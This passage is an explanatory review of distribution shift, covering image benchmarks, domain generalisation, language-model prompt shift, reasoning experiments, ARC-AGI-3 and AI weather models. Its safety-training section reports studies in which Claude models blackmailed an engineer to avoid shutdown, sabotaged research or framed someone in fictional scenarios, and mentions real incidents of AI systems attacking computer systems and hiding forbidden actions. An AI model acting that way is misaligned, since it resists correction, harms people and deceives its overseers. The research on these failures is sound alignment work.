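The matching itself was biased. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that about ten workers had judged each image, so every selection frequency was a noisy estimate. The candidate pool held many poor images, while the original test set had already been filtered. A candidate that nine of ten workers marked was therefore more likely to be a mediocre image that had scored well by chance than an original with the same score. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the rebuilt set. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6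 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point fall in accuracy.

Most of the well-known drop in accuracy thus came from images that people also found harder to match to their labels. This was still a distribution shift, but it is weaker evidence than it first seemed that models fail on changes people would not notice. The CIFAR-10 results are more troubling because Recht and colleagues found, in a small test with people, no significant difference in average human accuracy between the old and new images.

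### Shifts from real applications

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice, for example because a new hospital stains its tissue slides differently. The table gives six of the paper's results for ordinary training. Scores are percentages, but the measures differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

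| Task | What differs in the shifted test | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photos | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in photos of fields | Mainly location | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellites, worst region | Years | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing names in computer code | Code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |
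| Flagging toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |

A model may score lower on a shifted test set partly because the images are harder. The wheat model was trained mainly on images of European fields and tested on North American ones, where the plants may grow more densely and be harder to tell apart. To separate this difficulty from the effect of the shift, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on images from both continents and tested it on the same North American images. It scored 63.3%, so harder images cannot explain why the first model scored 49.6%. The tumour result lacks this control. Its 93.2% baseline comes from other images taken at the training hospitals, so some of the 23-point gap could reflect harder slides at the new hospital.

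A mixed model that does well on both kinds of data also shows that the correct answers for one do not contradict those for the other. This corresponds to a small λ in the bound on deployment error. Researchers who build a benchmark can estimate λ because they have labels for both kinds of data.

One set of tabular data shows why such controls matter. Koh and colleagues used records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and trained models to predict whether each person had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but distribution shift did not appear to be the cause. Training specifically on the groups or places with the worst results did not reduce the differences. The groups with the worst results were also not rare in the data, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of stops. Koh and colleagues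 attribute the differences to noisier data for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

WILDS excludes this dataset because the shift itself caused no appreciable fall in performance. For the same reason, it excludes tests of object recognition for driving in new locations, and of judging product reviews from new categories and later years. Because WILDS includes only datasets with a large fall, its ten datasets cannot show how often real shifts reduce performance, and their average fall is probably larger than the typical one.

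### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern in the ImageNet retest also appears in many other shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the original test against its accuracy on a shifted one. With both axes rescaled, the points often lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and for 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images. More training data from the same source, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

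Ben-David and colleagues' bound does not require results this regular. It limits how far the two error rates can differ, but models could scatter in any pattern within that limit. A developer who knows the line for a particular shift can predict a new model's accuracy on the shifted test set from its accuracy on the original one, even when the two are far apart.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. If the chance of a right answer on an image of difficulty τ is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set is

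Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to both axes then gives an exact straight line, because the quantity in brackets depends linearly on skill for every test set. If a harder test set lowers this quantity by 0.4 for every classifier, a model with 95% accuracy drops to 89% and one with 80% to 67%. The better model loses fewer percentage points, although the change in difficulty is the same for both. A smaller drop therefore does not prove that a model copes better with shifts in particular.

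Miller and colleagues derive a line in another way, by assuming that part of the shift moves the classes in a random direction unrelated to the model. With thousands of features, a random direction almost never coincides with the one a classifier relies on, so this movement has little effect on any classifier. The argument fails if the direction depends on what the models have learned, for instance because an adversary chose it.

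Their own experiments include clear exceptions. The line fits the camera-trap results only loosely, accounting for 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet and 54% among models trained from scratch. For tumour detection there is no precise line. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, but for 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

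Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the relation sometimes reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution do worse on the new one. In such cases, a study that selects models by their accuracy on the original distribution will discard the ones that do best on the new one before testing them there. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data can cause a reversal if the inputs also contain nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer. A model can fit a mislabelled example by relying on these features, and this can lower its accuracy when they change.

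### Whether the benchmarks cause the line

A spurious correlation is a relation in the training data that helps prediction there but may not hold elsewhere. If models rely on spurious correlations, raising their ordinary accuracy should sometimes lower their accuracy after a shift. This seems rare, because models with higher ordinary accuracy usually also have higher accuracy after a shift, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that it seems rare because most tests do not change the spurious correlations enough to hurt models that rely on them.

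In a textbook example, classifiers must distinguish cows, which usually stand on grass, from camels, which usually stand on sand. Suppose one classifier uses only the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time everywhere. Another uses only the background and is right whenever the background is the usual one, which is 95% of the time in training. On a new test set where 90% of backgrounds are the usual ones, the second classifier is still more accurate, at 90% versus 85%, and these scores don't reveal that it ignores the animal. The order reverses only when fewer than 85% of backgrounds are the usual ones. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition: the non-causal correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new data.

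Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They audited leading benchmark datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports their advice to prefer benchmarks without this pattern and to avoid averaging results across datasets, since the average can hide results from the few datasets that test for such reliance.

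The argument is sound for its stated purpose, but "misspecified" is too strong a word for the general case. A developer who wants to know how well a satellite model will do in later years can learn this from a dataset where models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies fall along a line. A benchmark chosen because it breaks this pattern contains a shift severe enough to reverse the ranking of models, but choosing it doesn't show whether a given hospital or farm will encounter such a shift.

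A linear trend in average accuracy can also hide groups of cases for which the trend reverses. Suppose 60% of a new hospital's patients belong to one group. One model is right for 90% of that group and 60% of the other patients, while a second is right for 85% and 90%. The second model has the higher average accuracy, 87% against 78%, but it is less accurate for the larger group. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches shifted test sets for subsets in which models with higher original accuracy have lower new accuracy. Some of the subsets it found contained more than half of the test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients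 with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

A search for reversals will tend to find some by chance, so the size of these subsets alone proves little. But chance is a less likely explanation here because the subsets are semantically coherent, meaning that their members share something recognisable, and because the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing spurious correlations with difficulty.

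### Ordinary training against methods built for robustness

Researchers have proposed many training methods to help models work in new domains, usually by using records of which hospital, camera or region each example came from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, matched the best results when carefully implemented. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains reported earlier largely to inconsistent evaluation.

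One source of inconsistency is how researchers choose a method's settings, such as the strength of a penalty. A developer must choose these before deployment, so a researcher who picks the settings that do best on the shifted test set is using information the developer would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings as incomplete.

Koh and colleagues tested three such methods on WILDS. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the averages and correlations of a network's features, like the alignment methods discussed earlier. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best classifier differs from one domain to another. Group-robust training minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. The table shows scores on the shifted tests.

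| Task | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use from satellites | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Names in computer code | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Toxic comments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Group-robust training scored lower than ordinary training on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was the toxic comments dataset, where the worst-served group is a minority present in the training data, which is the problem the method was designed for. Its score there was still far below the 92.2% average. CORAL and IRM improved on that dataset only because the implementation also showed the model more examples from the minority group.

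Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that if relying on spurious correlations does not lower a model's score on most benchmarks, ordinary training may do well partly because of how it is tested. The tumour data offer a partial check, because accuracy on the original distribution does not predict accuracy on the shifted data there. The robust methods did not outperform ordinary training on that dataset either, but scores varied by 6 to 8 points (one standard deviation) between repeated runs of the same method, so the comparison is largely inconclusive.

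Findings also differ on how best to choose training settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results by checking models on held-back data from the training domains than on data from another domain. Koh and colleagues found that checking them on a separate shifted set worked as well or better. One possible reason, they suggest, is that WILDS has many similar domains, such as hundreds of cameras, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark has a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photographs. A developer with data from only three hospitals is closer to the second situation.

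### Causal features and changes in the outcome

A more principled idea is to use only features that cause the outcome, which should protect a model against any change in the other correlations. In Storkey's smoking example, a model that predicts cancer from smoking habits should keep working after a smoking ban. A model that also used whether people carry a lighter might fail if smokers switched to vaping.

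The drawback of this restriction is that it discards everything else that predicts the outcome. Coughing blood does not cause lung cancer, but a model that ignored it would miss patients it could have found. In the cow and camel example, the classifier that relies on the stable feature is 10 points less accurate as long as the unstable feature keeps working. If the share of usual backgrounds might drop from 95% to 50%, the stable classifier has the higher expected accuracy only when the chance of that drop exceeds 10/45, or 22%. Someone who cares mainly about the worst case would choose the stable classifier even if the drop were much less likely.

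Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training domain, because such features might be causes. In WILDS, it scored below ordinary training on eight of the nine datasets where Koh and colleagues tried it. This is stronger evidence against IRM than against the idea of predicting from causes, because a photograph has no column for each cause and IRM has to discover stable features from pixels.

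Causal features also do not protect a model against concept shift, in which the effects of the causes change. Concept shift needs a different remedy from a shift in the inputs. A cow on a beach is still a cow, so a model can learn to recognise it from pictures of more varied scenes. In tabular data, the same row can lead to a different outcome in a new setting, often because the table omits something that matters, and more varied rows from the old setting will not reveal the change.

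Koh and colleagues describe such a case in genetics, where the task was to use DNA sequence and related measurements to predict where certain proteins bind. A protein can bind a sequence in one type of cell and not in another, because its partner proteins differ. No model they trained did well on all the cell types, even when its training data included every type. They write that many shifts in medicine are similar, such as when clinical procedures or the definition of a diagnosis change. Correcting the model would require labels from the new setting or a record of what changed.

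### Pretraining on images and captions

Developers now often start from a model already trained on a large, varied collection of images. This makes results on a shifted test harder to interpret, because the early training may have included the supposedly new domain. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on both the original and the shifted tests. On satellite images and CIFAR-10, however, the pretrained models' shifted accuracy was no better than their ordinary accuracy would predict from the trend among models without pretraining. On camera-trap photos, the relationship between the two accuracies was different. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a new camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

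They also tested CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, without training it on CIFAR-10. Both versions lay only slightly above the line on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. ImageNet models, also not trained on CIFAR-10, lay further above the line but still lost some accuracy on the rebuilt images. Since those models had not been fitted to the original images, this loss suggests that the new images are harder for current methods.

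CLIP's high scores on standard shift benchmarks are hard to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises the possibility that CLIP's pretraining data included test images, and finds that the domains within these benchmarks are not well separated. Neither observation proves that CLIP had seen a given picture. Even without exact copies, though, sketches are not a new domain for a model trained on millions of them. To separate robustness from familiarity, researchers would have to retrain the model without such images and test it again.

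Whichever explanation is right, the benefit is uneven. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-type models with corruptions designed for particular uses. Larger models were more robust, but even the strongest had weaknesses in specific domains. One of the paper's measures, how often a corruption changes the model's answer, requires no labels. A low rate is necessary for reliability but not sufficient, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

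### From test scores to deployment

Biologists have run into these limits when using other people's models. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, an opinion article in *PLOS Biology*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that researchers wrongly treat test scores as evidence that a model will work anywhere. They cite Tabak and colleagues (2020), who trained a network on more than 3 million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States. The network was about 97% accurate within its training domain but about 36% accurate on the other dataset where it did worst. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also cite a study of bird flocks in which the models with the best standard scores did not give the most accurate results when people checked them by hand.

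The examples do not support their broader suggestion that most or all current measures of transfer are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. The examples were chosen to illustrate a problem, and 36% is the lowest result in its study. Miller and colleagues' lines show that ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well for some shifts, including a real one in satellite images. But a developer cannot know in advance that a new deployment will follow a known line, and the prediction failed badly for the tumour models.

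The expected harm from a shift depends on how often the shift occurs, how many extra errors it causes and how much harm each error does. Shifted test sets measure only the extra errors, so even a perfect forecast of accuracy would not be enough to estimate the harm. The tumour benchmark, for instance, measures accuracy per small patch of tissue, not per patient. The drop in accuracy from 93% to 70% does not show how many of the new errors were missed tumours and how many were false alarms, or whether a pathologist would have caught them.

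O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which they expect a model to work. They also want papers to link to online tools that let readers try a model on their own labelled data, because they consider a test on data from the deployment itself the only true evaluation. With a few dozen images, such a test would reveal a fall like the one from 97% to 36%, but it would give almost no information about a condition that appears once in 10,000 images.

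## Experiments with language models on unfamiliar inputs

Large language models learn from so much text that few subjects are entirely new to them. An image classifier trained on slides from three hospitals has never processed slides from a fourth, but a language model's training text probably mentions most of the diseases, laws and road signs a user might ask about. Broad training might therefore remove the problem of distribution shift, or the problem might remain in cases that are harder to recognise as unfamiliar. Because training data are usually undisclosed, outside researchers study the question by fine-tuning models (training them further) on smaller datasets they choose, training small models from scratch, or inventing new tasks.

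### Prompts from other months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested whether a model fine-tuned on one set of people's prompts serves other people as well. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept 479,000 opening prompts in English, together with the responses, and divided them in three ways:

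- By time, into 12 consecutive periods of equal size, which they call months. Models trained on earlier months answered prompts from later ones (64 settings).
- By user group, into eight groups defined by when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day (56 settings).
- By place, into nine cities and regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo (72 settings).

The experiment had 192 settings and 27 different training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each training set, which produced 81 models. In each setting, they compared a fine-tuned model with the same base model fine-tuned on prompts that matched the test. These prompts came from the same user group or place as the test, or from all months up to and including the test month. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o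 judged which response was better.

The table shows the results, in per cent, for the models trained on the other prompts. The paper's rates add up to slightly less than 100%. The last column gives the MAUVE score, which measures the similarity between training and test prompts from 0 to 1. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

| Difference between training and test | Lost | Won | Tied | Similarity |
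|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44 | 37 | 16 | 0.54 |
| User group | 87 | 2 | 9 | 0.61 |
| Place | 88 | 1 | 9 | 0.05 |

The average loss rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model lost, was 73%. It does not measure a fall in accuracy, and a model can lose a comparison with a response that is only slightly worse. Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. That would be about 41% of all comparisons for the time settings, where the actual rate of 44% shows a small effect. It would be about 45% for user groups and places, where the actual rates were nearly twice as high.

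The user groups' prompts were more similar to each other than prompts from different months were, yet the loss rate was twice as high. The design may explain much of this, since the two models' training periods overlapped in the time settings (months 0 to 2 and months 0 to 5, for example), while in the other settings their training prompts came from separate groups or places. Similarity alone cannot explain the difference, because prompts from Tokyo and California had a similarity of 0.54, the same as the average for time, and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts still lost 77% of its comparisons.

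A few heavy users may also have inflated the loss rates. Seegmiller and Preum found that people who sent many prompts often reused templates, and both Pennsylvania prompts printed in the paper are requests for a script about college sport. If one person's variations on a template were in both the test and the opponent's training set, the opponent had an advantage that had little to do with Pennsylvania. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but that would not remove variations. They also don't report how often a model trained on one random sample of prompts loses to a model trained on another, which would have provided a baseline.

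The study is most relevant to companies that fine-tune a small model for a particular group of users, such as those of a medical chatbot, and gives them a reason to collect new prompts when new kinds of users arrive. A larger model did not help within the range tested. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 89% of its comparisons across user groups, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 85%. But the leading models are much larger and are trained on far more varied prompts, so these rates may not apply to them.

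### Rare answers and rare tasks

A prompt about a familiar subject can still require an answer that rarely occurs in text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by the linguist R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, predicted that language models would make errors on such prompts because they learn by predicting the next word of internet text. For example, forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words has exactly one right answer, whether or not the letters spell a word. The paper predicted that models would still do better when the right answer was probable text, and that the probability of the input would also matter, but less.

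A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the prompt makes the correct string of letters 50 times as likely as a similar-looking word, but the word is 1,000 times as common in text. A model that multiplies the two ratios gives the correct string odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5%. If the word were only 5 times as common, the probability would be 91%. A program that simply copies the letters would find both cases equally easy. These errors are hard to spot because the wrong answer looks more normal than the right one, as when a summary of a patient's notes replaces an unusual dose with a common one.

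In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to write out its reasoning before answering. It did better than earlier models, but it was still more accurate when the answer or the task was common, and it needed fewer words of reasoning in those cases. In the calculation above, writing out each letter might raise the first ratio from 50 to 50,000. The correct string would then have a probability of 98% against the very common word and 99.99% against the less common one. Reasoning would remove most of the errors, but those left would still be mostly on rare answers. Because o1 dates from 2024, its results do not show how large the effect is in current models.

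### Reasoning steps outside the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of undisclosed training data by training models from scratch on an artificial task. The task uses two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result.

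The models' whole output was correct every time on combinations that were in the training data. When the models had trained on three of the four possible combinations and were tested on the fourth, their whole output was correct in 0.01% of cases. It was never correct when the test included an operation absent from training.

Replacing the letters twice returns the original string, so APPLE should become NCCYR and then APPLE again. Models trained on the other three combinations always got the first step right but almost always got the final answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models followed the most similar combination they knew, which was replacing the letters and then moving one. Models trained only to replace and then move made the opposite mistake when the test asked them to move and then replace. Their final answers were always right, since the order does not affect the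 result, but their written steps were always wrong. Those steps would have misled anyone who read them to learn how the model reached its answer.

Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters so that the output had four. The results were similar for models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and for two pretrained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters that the researchers fine-tuned on the task.

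The failure on new combinations is more troubling than the failure on unseen operations. A model that has never encountered an operation has no information about what its name means, so it could pass that test only by luck. For the new combinations, the training data did show what each operation does. However, a model can fit three training combinations equally well by memorising each one or by learning the two rules, and training on thousands of combinations would more strongly favour learning the rules. Exact match is also a strict measure, and the output on the new combinations scored 0.69 out of 1 for overlap with the correct text.

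Zhao and colleagues also prove that the expected loss in deployment exceeds the training loss by at most 2B times the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions, plus a term for the limited sample, where B is the largest possible loss. This upper limit does not explain the failures, because it allows a high loss but does not imply one. If the two distributions have no cases in common, the distance is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is higher than any possible loss.

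Fine-tuning fixed the problem, and the models learned the new kind of example quickly even though it made up only about 0.015% of the data, or 15 in 100,000 examples. This helps explain why broad training works so well, since a huge collection of text will contain at least a few examples of most skills. It also makes it hard to show that a task is new to a commercial model, because a few web pages in the training data might have been enough to teach it.

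These experiments cannot support the paper's broader conclusion that step-by-step reasoning is a mirage outside the training distribution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the model could not have copied the solutions. It may have combined familiar methods, but the small models failed to combine familiar operations.

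### Games designed to be new

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games meant to be unfamiliar to both people and models. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that frontier models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

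The two setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. These differences can greatly affect scores. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the standard setup, which The Decoder attributes to the setup discarding the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize wants a common setup so that it can compare companies fairly, and now publishes both scores. The adapted score may better predict how a product will cope with unfamiliar situations, since the product includes these memory features.

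The rise in scores could reflect wider generalisation or wider training coverage. ARC Prize takes these scores from games it does not publish. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the earlier versions of the test, explains that this practice is meant to reduce overfitting and contamination. Memorised solutions are therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise. However, some of the games are public, and a developer could invent thousands more like them for training. The hidden games would then be new cases from a familiar distribution. Scores also started low and rose quickly on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). By that December, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Mowshowitz gives a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

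The way GPT-6 Astra played is evidence that it generalised. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan its moves. A model that had only memorised sequences of moves could not do this in a game it had never encountered.

Both explanations could be true, because practice on many games could teach a general procedure for working out rules. Separating them would require a test in a format that did not exist when the model was trained. A new test comes closest to this when models are first scored on it. The first scores, in March, were below 1%, but the standard setup probably lowered them. Running the March models on an adapted setup would show how much of the later rise came from memory.

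ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. The games also allow trial and error, since a wrong move uses up only one action and the model learns something from it. A model that advises a patient or steers a car may not get a second attempt, so being able to learn a new situation by exploring it offers less protection there.

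### Safety training as a case of shift

Developers train language models to behave well on a limited set of examples and rely on that behaviour carrying over to other uses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates a case in which it did not. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the scenarios the models acted on their own and used tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the safety training had not prepared the models for such situations, so they followed patterns from their original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

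They then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data. The table shows how often each version misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
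| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test could nearly eliminate misbehaviour on the test, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice to users had the best overall result on an older version of the audit, even though its data looked much less like the test. A developer who trains directly on a test can no longer use it to learn how the model behaves in other situations. Tuning an image model's settings on the shifted test set creates the same problem.

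The advice data differed from the test scenarios more in form than in content. They concerned users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the test scenarios presented the model with the same temptation. The model carried over a way of reasoning about that temptation from a person's situation to its own. The quality of the explanations mattered greatly. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

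In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Listing tools in the training conversations also sped up improvement, although the model had no need to use them. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they tested a limited range of scenarios, mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

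Other experiments found less carry-over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, or on the same number about AIs that choose badly, before training it to reason. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good examples behaved best, followed by a model trained on neither set, then the model trained on bad examples. On chat tests less similar to the documents, the good and bad examples mostly had similar effects. On tests where the model acted as an agent, neither set had a clear effect.

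The two companies' findings are compatible. OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing in particular scenarios, while Anthropic's explained the principles behind the choices. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, whereas Anthropic's experiments on whether the effect lasts included training for harmlessness. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic got a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories. Documents may work mainly by influencing what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on the documents they learned from first. The documents then act as an inductive bias, like a preference for simple curves when several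 fit the same points.

Anthropic's later assessment is less optimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes seven months after the experiments and draws on experience with newer models.

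Safety training can also fail to carry over to long conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer, possibly because long conversations were rare in training. But even if the safeguards did not weaken, a longer conversation would be more likely to contain a failure because it has more replies. If each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, a conversation with 500 replies would have a 39% chance of at least one violation. To detect weakening, a developer has to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in the same conversations.

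OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists longer interactions among the areas where the company is still expanding its tests. Tests can also differ from real use in ways that models detect. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One might expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when watched. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use but, as with many of the image models, the tests were more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how often each would fail.

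## Experiments with weather models and storms missing from training

Gaps in training data are easier to study in weather models than in language models, because many weather models learn from the same public archive. A researcher can delete every strong storm from that archive, train a model on the rest and test it on strong storms. Comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on the full archive shows how much of any failure is due to the missing storms.

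### How an AI weather model learns

Conventional forecasting programs solve physical equations for the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from past weather, usually from ERA5, an archive made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals over several decades.

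FourCastNet, the model in the deletion experiment, takes 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, at every point of a global grid and predicts their values six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, and θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. For a five-day forecast, the model applies M in 20 steps, using each output as the next input. The formula contains no physical laws, so the model's inductive bias determines what it predicts from a state unlike any in the archive.

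### Deleting the strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet could learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure in hectopascals (hPa), with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. They prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

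| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random removal | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong storms |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
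| No strong North Atlantic storms | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The 988 hPa limit removes roughly the storms in Categories 3 to 5 of the five-category hurricane scale. Each sample is a snapshot of the whole globe, so removing a storm also removes the weather everywhere else at that moment. The set with random removals shows whether losing a quarter of the data worsens the model in itself.

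Sun and colleagues trained five models on each of the five training sets, using different random starting parameters. They tested the 25 models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which they defined as storms whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They ran each model from 51 slightly different starting states, so each training set produced 255 forecasts per storm.

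Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa, according to a later summary by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues in *SIAM News*. Almost all forecasts from the full and random-removal models had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

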